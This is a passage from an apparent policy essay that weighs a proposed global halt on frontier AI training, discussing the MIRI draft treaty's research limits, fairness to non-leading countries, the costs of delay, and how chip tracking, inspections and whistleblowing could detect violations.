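The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea, because of algorithmic progress. Historically, the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen each year to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. Some advances are much more sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of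 about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Counting chips would be useless if someone found a way to build AI that didn't need many of them.

The restrictions would therefore cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

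Yudkowsky's "no exceptions" applies to every state, but some uses might be exempt. The technical body could permit training runs above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving cars or medical technology, though either the United States or China could veto them. Military data centres would have the same limits as others, but inspectors might have less access to them.

If training methods have kept improving at the historical rate since the draft came out, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves about as much as one of 3 × 10^24 did in 2025. DeepSeek used roughly the larger amount to train V3, a model the ban was supposed to catch. Lowering the threshold would solve this, and the draft has a procedure for doing so.

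The other problem is harder to fix. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up the building of its successors, a halt that began today would have to control what people do with existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues could let people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to do much AI research. They warned that this could change and that controls on use would be more invasive, which is their main reason for not waiting until the danger is obvious.

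They also acknowledge that a halt has drawbacks, though they think racing to superintelligence is worse. The world would give up some beneficial AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, secrets might leak during inspections, and governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers.

### Why a partial halt would not last

A halt for everyone is much harder to arrange than a halt for one or two countries, so its supporters need to explain why a smaller one wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

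The six-month figure has held up fairly well. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's estimate that Chinese models with downloadable weights were four months behind (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In November Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

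Other estimates measure performance instead of time. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, although a Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap. Nobody can convert these percentages into months, but they make it hard to argue that the American lead is much longer than Scher and colleagues thought.

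However, today's gap may not be a good measure of how long the United States could pause before China caught up. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that Chinese developers get part of their capability from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in their own work. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would lose some of that help.

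The delay from a pause by the United States alone could depend heavily on whether China slows down too. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in two years and China six months later. If the United States stops and China keeps up its pace, superintelligence arrives in two and a half years, a delay of six months. If China's progress drops to half its former speed, superintelligence arrives in five years, a delay of three years. China might also speed up once it saw a chance to lead. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

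An American pause might be worth more than its critics think, though it wouldn't be a permanent solution. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first, as a sacrifice to show that it took the danger seriously, and use its lead to negotiate with everyone else. This works only if the lead is long enough for a negotiation. Barnett and Scher think the United States would probably have to stop at the same time as China if the lead is as short as the 2026 estimates suggest.

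The two-year figure for everyone else is harder to check, because the 2026 estimates compare only the United States and China. But Chinese companies give away the weights of strong models, so a third country could start from one of those. Scher and colleagues would deal with this partly by refusing to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out of the agreement, and NPT+ relies on the same kind of export control. Both sides agree that the next country must be stopped from catching up, but they disagree about whether the leaders should stop as well.

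### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Opponents of a halt can reply that it would stop research that might make superintelligence safe. Some faults may appear only in more capable systems, in which case researchers limited to older models would spend the halt solving the wrong problems. More capable models might also do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI once had a team that aimed to automate alignment research, and Anthropic has also made this a focus.

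Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI capable enough to solve the alignment problem quickly may be too dangerous to build. Researchers would also need some reason to trust the work of a system they hadn't yet aligned.

Under the draft, researchers could still run and examine existing models. They have plenty left to learn from these models, particularly if people understand only 3% of what goes on inside them. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, got their results on older versions of Claude.

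But the draft would hinder some safety research. A new method of alignment training would need official approval for use in any run above 10^22 FLOP. If the method also made models more capable, it might fall under the research ban, and training that makes a model follow instructions better often makes it more useful too. A later version of the draft could protect this work more clearly, though the protection would also create a loophole.

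Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity might not survive a mistake. They conclude that such systems should not be built yet, but a critic could also doubt that any amount of work on weaker systems will be enough. If the critic is right, a halt would give researchers more time but no obvious way to use it. This is a serious objection to the idea that a halt leads to safe superintelligence, but a much weaker argument for building superintelligence now.

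### Whether a halt stores up a sudden jump

During a halt, training might stop while factories kept making chips and researchers kept coming up with ideas. When the halt ended, developers could use all the new chips and ideas at once, and AI might make several years' worth of progress in a few months. Society would get less warning than if progress had been steady.

The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year (an invented rate) and methods keep getting three times as efficient each year. After a five-year halt on training alone, a developer with the same share of the world's chips would have 32 times as much computing power and methods 243 times as efficient, which together equal a nearly 8,000-fold increase in compute. If a ban on research also held for those five years, only the 32-fold increase from chips would remain.

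This is another reason for the draft's restrictions on research. The draft is looser about chips. It restricts research into better ones but lets factories keep making the current kind under supervision, because people would want them for running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a country with a large stock of chips could abandon the agreement and build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they think inspectors can track them, and anyone who doubts this should probably want a stricter halt.

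Ending the halt as planned would also be less dangerous than having it collapse, because governments could raise the limit gradually and see what happened. The pile-up is therefore mostly a problem if the halt breaks down.

Emery-Xu and colleagues raised a related worry that a cap lets followers catch up until many competitors are close to a breakthrough. The MIRI draft partly avoids this because its cap is well below the amount of compute the leaders have already used to train models. According to MIRI, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Under the draft, no follower could legally train another on that scale. Followers could still build up chips and expertise, so they might be closer behind when the halt ended.

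Under an exclusive regime, new chips and ideas don't pile up unused, because members use them as they arrive. If that kept progress gradual, people could learn from small failures before they faced large ones, which would be an advantage over a halt. But Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do most AI research, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years, so members could face a sudden jump in capabilities even without a halt.

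## The case that a halt for everyone is fairer

People who want a universal halt often say it would be fairer, as well as safer, than letting a few states build. They have at least four different reasons, which they tend not to distinguish. Some of these reasons depend on superintelligence being dangerous, and one is strongest if it is safe.

### Four reasons to call a halt fairer

A global halt would hold every state to the same rule, whereas NPT+ would rank Brazil below the United States even though Brazil had done nothing to earn that.

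If superintelligence turned out to be safe, fairness would still be a reason to object to letting only a few states build it, but it would no longer be a reason for a halt, because letting every state build it would also treat them equally. A halt would then make states equal by denying all of them something good. Philosophers call this levelling down, and few people think it is worth doing for its own sake.

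Another complaint is that a few states would be gambling with everyone's lives for their own gain. Suppose, for illustration, that an American or Chinese project has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected death toll is about 820 million, including around 650 million people in countries that had no part in the decision. People accept some risks that others impose on them, such as being hit by a car, but most pedestrians also travel by car or bus and can vote for lower speed limits, whereas Brazilians have no vote on what the United States or China builds. This complaint disappears if superintelligence is safe, and it weakens if the builders share the gains, because Brazil would then be running the risk partly for its own benefit.

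The worry about monopoly assumes instead that the builders keep control and their system does what they ask. Scher and colleagues think this could bring the builders unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would hold it. The first to build such a system would have a motive to stop others from following, and probably the means. The NPT keeps one kind of weapon from most countries but leaves them free to invent nearly everything else. A superintelligence, however, might do most of the world's inventing, so a country without one could depend on the owners for new medicines and industries for as long as the owners liked. At least one person signed the Statement on Superintelligence for this reason.

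This worry applies even if superintelligence is safe. But in that case, states could prevent a monopoly without a halt: they could own the system jointly, or more of them could build their own. So the worry is a clearer argument against letting only a few states build superintelligence than for a halt.

The complaint about risk assumes that the builders lose control of superintelligence, while the complaint about monopoly assumes that they keep it. A Brazilian diplomat can still make both complaints, because she doesn't know which will happen and Brazil could do badly either way. Her case fails only if superintelligence is likely to be both safe and widely shared.

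The remaining reason is that a halt for everyone would give rivals evidence of the leading country's motives. A government that calls frontier AI too dangerous for other countries, and keeps building it, may be sincere, but its rivals can't tell, because it would say the same thing if it only wanted to stay ahead. This is why Yudkowsky wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. A country that stops while ahead gives up something valuable, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to win. Stopping would show sincerity even if the country were mistaken about the danger, although the sacrifice would then be pointless.

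However, a halt also suits a leader who is about to lose the lead. If Chinese models are a few months behind and gaining, officials in Beijing could see an American offer to halt development as a bid for advantage. Scher and colleagues cite past treaties that made strong powers give up weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Their own draft would require less of the leaders, who would have to admit each other's inspectors but could keep the chips and models they already had.

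### What a halt would freeze

A ban on new frontier models sets a country back less if it already has some. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity (Stuff, *AI in Africa*, 2025). One could fairly object that an equal halt would apply the same rule to everyone when that rule best suited the two leading countries.

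Of the leads that the MIRI draft would freeze, the lead in models would be the hardest to close. The owners of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could keep using them. Without a special exception, a Brazilian company could never use more than a tenth as much compute to train its own model, however good its engineers were.

The lead in chips would be easier to narrow. AI chips typically last only a few years, and members could normally buy new ones from each other, so Brazil could catch up somewhat if it had the money. But the Council could limit the world's yearly production to replacements and a modest expansion. Most new chips would then presumably go to the countries with the most chips to replace.

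The agreement would treat countries less equally on chip factories. The Dutch company ASML could not sell a lithography machine to a factory in Brazil, even if Brazil had joined, unless the United States and China both approved. Scher and colleagues have a good security reason for this, since a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. But the countries that make advanced chips today would still keep the business.

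People who already know how to build frontier AI would keep that knowledge during a halt, while members could not teach the banned research to newcomers. This lead in skill would probably shrink over a long halt as experts retire.

How much a frozen lead counts against a halt depends on the alternative. Under an exclusive regime, Brazil would stay about where it is while the leaders moved further ahead, so the frozen lead is a poor reason to prefer that regime. It is a better reason to prefer a race, at least for a country that expects to catch up. China has more to lose from a freeze than Brazil does, and a country in that position might leave the agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty let Britain and the United States keep larger fleets than Japan, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

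NPT+ might still be better for Brazil in one way. If the club shared access generously, Brazilians could use better systems every year, even as their country fell further behind the owners. A halt would keep the gap roughly where it was, but the systems Brazilians used would improve much more slowly. People can reasonably disagree about whether the wider gap or the slower improvement is worse.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) contrasts a global halt with nonproliferation agreements, which may do more to preserve the status quo. The halt is meant to end once the problems of superintelligence are solved. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about freezing the current lead if the halt lasts ten years. But Scher and colleagues say it might have to last for decades, which would seem much like a permanent freeze to the people living through it.

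### Who would run the halt

The MIRI draft would hold the United States, China and Brazil to the same limits, but it would not give them equal power over the rules.

| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Changing the agreement | The two can do it alone | May suggest changes |
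| Approving the larger permitted training runs | Both must approve every run, including each other's | No say |
| Short-notice "challenge" inspections | Either can block one | May request one |
| Information that inspectors collect | Receive all of it | No right to all of it |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | Pay nothing |

Some of these powers go further than those of the nuclear states, which can't amend the NPT by themselves. Under the draft, the United States and China could rewrite Brazil's obligations without its consent. Brazil could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

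The inspection rules are also lopsided. As drafted, a challenge inspection would need the approval of both Council members, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American site. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The draft also suggests that American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors in organisations there. Inspectors might even fit chips with a switch that lets the Council turn them off.

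The other members would have some power. Each would have a representative on the body that decides which research to restrict, and all of them could attend a review conference every three years. The Council could invite some of them to its debates, but they could not vote.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting "the underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement can work unless both the United States and China join, and neither is likely to join a body that could overrule it. Fewer vetoes also make it easier to change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Scher and colleagues say the Council could grow, and they leave its membership to negotiation. But MIRI's own summary of the draft describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

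This explains well why the two leaders would each need a veto, but not why nobody else should have a vote or why each leader should be able to block an inspection of itself. A larger Council wouldn't necessarily be fairer, either. Scher and colleagues expect new seats to go to states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, so the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, would probably get a seat well before Nigeria. A few rotating seats for other members would probably slow the Council down a little, but they would give the rest of the world some representation.

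So the draft gives some states more power than others over the rules, but it prohibits all of them from building frontier AI. The prohibition matters more for the complaint about imposed risk, because it protects Brazil from an American experiment whether or not Brazil helped to write the rules. But the unequal powers weaken the claim that a leader who stops isn't seeking an advantage, because the United States and China would gain a good deal of control over everyone else's AI industry in return for giving up building frontier AI.

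### Countries that refuse to join

Countries outside the agreement would face much harsher treatment. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from these countries and limiting their access to raw materials for the AI supply chain. Their supply of chips would shrink as existing ones wore out. They might still be able to rent monitored chips inside member states over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say members could cut this off too.

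The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. Suppose Brazil stayed out and trained a very large model to help its hospitals. Members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. They would have to keep the force proportionate and could not use it as a pretext to seize territory. The Council would judge afterwards whether an attack had been justified, but either of its two members could presumably block a finding against itself.

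A universal halt requires some pressure on holdouts, because it would not be universal if they could build. NPT+ would deny chips to outsiders too. But Brazil could join the halt and be under the same limits as the United States, whereas it could not join the NPT+ club however well it behaved. Forcing a rule on others seems less unfair if one also obeys it.

Still, a country that signs because it would otherwise struggle to buy phones has consented only weakly. MIRI also proposes rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and costs. These promises are sensible, but none of the fifteen articles in MIRI's summary of the draft obliges anyone to keep them. The NPT at least gives states without nuclear weapons a written right to peaceful nuclear technology.

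### Who pays for waiting

A halt would postpone whatever good superintelligence might do, and some people would die before they could benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive today. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now gives people more expected years than never building it when

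(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

But a halt can be temporary. In Bostrom's other models, where safety research lowers the risk over time, the best wait is often between a few months and a few years. It is longer when the risk starts high and falls slowly. In many cases he favours moving quickly until developers have the necessary capability, then pausing briefly before full use. He says his models alone don't imply any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong in ways the models leave out.

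These waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that before superintelligence everyone has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 1 in 130 of the people alive. Over the next few years, waiting would therefore lead to roughly a third as many deaths as his models imply. By a cruder count, removing a 10% chance of extinction would save as many people as die from all causes in 13 years.

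The people who died during a halt would mostly be old or sick, and Bostrom argues that they should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do. He argues the same for the poor, who have less to lose and more to gain. Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to the worst-off, and doing so therefore makes the best date for superintelligence earlier. Bostrom thinks this holds for poor countries too, because their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

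The complaint that building AI imposes risk on people without their permission also applies to a halt. An 80-year-old in Brazil would lose a chance of a cure so that her grandchildren, and everyone else's, would be safer. She might agree to this, but nobody would ask her.

However, her chance of a cure depends on who gets the benefits. Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that the leading countries would gain more than others, which is a large part of the dispute over an exclusive regime. His simplest model can show why this matters. Suppose someone outside the leading countries has a one-in-ten chance of getting the new medicine and otherwise lives another 40 years. Her expected remaining life is then 176 years instead of 1,400, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 77%. If her chance is one in a hundred, the highest risk worth taking falls to 25%. People with worse access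 should accept less risk, although on these assumptions they should still accept quite a lot.

These calculations depend mostly on the prospect of a 1,400-year life. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and some of his models therefore give less weight to each extra year. The calculations also leave out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Not everyone in later life shares his conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65.

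The MIRI draft would still allow medical research and the use of existing models during a halt. If this work led to major advances, a long halt would do much less harm. In Bostrom's example, a discovery cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years, and waiting 50 years for superintelligence then carries a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence will bring such gains quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. The same obstacles would presumably slow a superintelligence's treatments too, at least at first.

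People could also adapt existing models to local needs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, that a model learns from. A university in Nairobi could therefore train a downloaded model with 70 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens of Swahili, probably more than anyone has collected, before it needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Neither the university nor anyone else could build a model much better than today's.

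### Views from Africa, Asia and Latin America

People in the countries that an exclusive regime would leave out disagree among themselves about this. Gift Kugara Mawire, in *What the call to ban AI super intelligence means for Zim, Africa*, is sympathetic to a ban. He wants the future of intelligence to stay in human hands, and Zimbabwe and the rest of Africa to help design a just digital order instead of imitating other people's.

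The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objects to exclusion from AI, but its argument points towards building more of it. Its *Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025) argues that developing and adopting AI is more urgent for Africa because a few actors control most of the world's data and computing power. *Africa must not only fuel the AI revolution it must shape it* (2026), a South African opinion piece in Daily Maverick, accepts that human-level AI could transform health care or concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. It calls on the African Union to hold a summit so that Africans help to write the rules.

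Others think the debate should start with the harm that AI already does, rather than with superintelligence. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, a commentary in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, puts that harm ahead of any threat to humanity's future. One of its examples is software that may reject Tuareg names as invalid because its designers had Western names in mind. A statement on the website of CIPESA, an African internet policy group, asks for a global moratorium on the sale and use of systems that endanger human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. It also asks for worldwide funding for AI that people in the Global South build and run themselves. Someone could agree with all of this and either support or oppose a halt on frontier AI.

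A more common demand is for a say in the rules. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* warns that Africa faces "severe risks of exclusion" from governing AI as well as developing it. That objection would apply to both NPT+ and a Council of two. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* says that many governance models assume strong regulators and mature infrastructure, which many African countries lack. The MIRI draft would give each member 120 days to find and register its large chip clusters, and would require an agency to police AI research. A country with hardly any chips would have little to register, but MIRI accepts that the costs of monitoring could deter smaller countries from joining.

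Governments have mostly asked for capacity-building, meaning help with things like infrastructure and skills, rather than a halt. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries.

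The United States and China have both been recruiting partners. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Joining either doesn't show what a government thinks of a halt. But a government that mainly wants data centres and engineers would get neither from a rule that merely stopped those two countries from building frontier AI. To persuade it that a halt was fair, supporters would probably have to write the promised computing access and financial help into the treaty.

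## Whether violations of a global halt could be detected and stopped

Even a halt that treated every state fairly would fail if one of them could secretly break it, and sceptics think this would be easy. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible sites, and inspectors can walk through a hall of centrifuges and see what it does. AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talented people, which are spread across the world economy, and inspectors learn much less from looking at a model than at a reactor. Knowledge also spreads, and nobody can uninvent it. Within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making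 Huawei phone chips that the controls were meant to block.

MIRI accepts that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the restraint of everyone inside it. If five governments tried to cheat during a halt, and inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each one, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would not be caught.

Not every secret project would succeed. Amir's list also groups together things that differ greatly in how hard they are to hide. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but 50,000 AI chips use about as much electricity as a large town. Inspectors have something to look for as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of chips, and much of the dispute is about how long that will be the case.

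### What a halt has to enforce

Enforcing a halt means keeping chips from countries that refuse to join, checking that the leading states have stopped, and limiting research that would let people build frontier AI with fewer chips.

A regime that lets only a few states build must also keep chips from outsiders, so smuggling is as much a problem for it as for a halt. A fair comparison therefore depends on how much harder the other two tasks make a halt.

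### Keeping chips from outsiders

New chips are the easiest to track, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories make the processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Under the MIRI draft, governments would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

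Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would be technically sufficient today, because governments could stop production at the few factories involved if tracking failed. They don't assess whether companies or governments would accept it. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complicated.

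Much of the work of detecting and stopping violations uses tools that governments already have, such as export licences, customs checks and sales records. Chips that securely report their own location are still in development.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC shows the limits of export controls aimed at China, but under a halt that China had joined, inspectors would also be counting chips at SMIC's factories. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, no outside country could realistically make the best AI chips. An American-led club that excluded China would find it harder to keep chips from outsiders than the members of a global halt would.

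### Finding hidden data centres

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these are probably doing ordinary work for small companies, but the figure gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

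Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection threshold of 10,000 depends on that one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that tried to hide a site might be able to conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents or, with much more difficulty, 100,000.

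How much a missed site matters depends on what it could train. The times below assume that each H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at full speed and that training uses half of this. (Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which would halve the times.)

| H100-equivalents | Would inspectors find them? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
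| 100,000 | Very likely, unless a state hides them well | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless a state hides them | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | Often not | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | Probably not | 8 months | 64 years |
| 16 | The draft allows them | 4 years | 400 years |

A secret project that goes beyond the existing frontier is a bigger worry than one that only just breaks the ban. A cluster that inspectors could easily miss would reach 10^24 FLOP, and so break the ban, in less than a month. But developers passed 10^24 FLOP long ago, so another model of that size, trained with the same methods, would add little danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than six years to match that with today's methods, though it could improve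 an existing model sooner.

If AI methods stopped improving, inspectors could miss many small sites without disaster. They would mostly need to find sites with 10,000 or more chips, which is roughly what satellites can do now. The serious gap is that a government could hide a large site.

Inspectors could visit a site they suspected. The MIRI draft would give a country 24 hours to let them in, and allow at most 20 of these challenge inspections per country each year. If a country had 5,000 data centres and was hiding chips in one of them, 20 random visits would have only a 0.4% chance of finding it, so inspectors would need information from a spy, a satellite or an employee. They would also need governments willing to request an inspection. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the right to demand a short-notice inspection, but none has ever used it, according to *Verifying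 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

### Checking what known chips are doing

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors in a declared data centre would have to tell running a model from training one. Inspectors could limit the connections between small groups of chips. Chips training a large model together have to exchange updates constantly, so this would make large-scale training too slow to be practical. People could still run models, because chips answering users' questions can work in small groups that hardly communicate with each other. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and network traffic, or repeat a sample of the work the owner had declared and see whether the results matched.

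The conventional tools for verifying a halt already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The tools specific to AI are less mature. Scher described them in August 2025 as early-stage research, and a year later Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers was still working on the technology. Scher and colleagues think monitoring devices inside AI chips could take two to five years to become secure against a capable government, though weaker versions might be ready within months.

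Inspectors could check that chips run only approved models or that training stays within agreed limits, a distinction Lui (2026) draws in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Checking training is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. If only the easier check is ready when a halt begins, the halt may have to be stricter than the MIRI draft, which lets universities and companies train medium-sized models with approval.

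If none of these methods works, inspectors can turn the chips off and make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort, and it needs no new technology. But businesses and hospitals would lose the AI they rely on, making the halt far more disruptive. Governments could already check known chips in this crude way, so better monitoring would mainly make the checks less disruptive.

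### Why the MIRI draft limits research

Everything so far assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing many chips. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At half use, these perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second,

and would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Now suppose that methods improve threefold a year. After two years, reaching the same capability takes only

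10^24 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the same 16 chips could perform in about 160 days. After four years they would need 18 days. Nobody would have smuggled a chip or broken the limit on unmonitored hardware. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study, and newer estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the cost of running models of a given ability, also found about three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found a median of about ten, but its individual estimates ranged from two to 400, and it calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's ability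 falls. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is 1.6 when model size and the amount of data stay the same.

| Source | Improvement per year | Time 16 H100s would need after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 19 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 160 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times | 15 days |
| MIRI | 60 times | 10 hours |

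These sources partly measure different things. The highest figure is the most relevant to someone secretly copying today's models, but some of that speed presumably comes from learning from better models, which would stop arriving during a halt. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data, in which case officials who watched only algorithms would miss most of the progress. An earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), suggests that many gains depend on large-scale training, so a small hidden cluster might benefit much less than the table implies.

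These rates also reflect companies' enormous spending on research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its usual pace, a year's improvement would take ten years, and the 16 chips would still need 16 months. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas. Still, even an imperfectly enforced ban on research could delay progress by many years.

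### Watching researchers

Governments would have trouble proving that secret research had stopped. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips. Inspectors could also review the training code run on declared chips and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might then be unable to use its discoveries in the largest data centres.

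Governments would find it easier to monitor researchers than ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them regularly and track where they work. Governments could also reward people who report violations. The SEC, America's financial regulator, pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects from a case, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues say governments could already use interviews, whistleblower schemes and ordinary spying. AI programs that check a company's code for banned research would need more work.

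Whistleblowing works much better against large projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. With 200 people, the chance that nobody reports it within three years is about 0.2%. With ten people it is 74%. (A government would choose loyal people and threaten them, so real projects would probably leak less often than this.)

Scher, who has every reason to want a research ban to be verifiable, called verification one of the plan's weak points in 2025 and was still uncertain about it in 2026. This difficulty is the strongest enforcement argument for a club over a halt, because NPT+ would let its members' researchers work freely.

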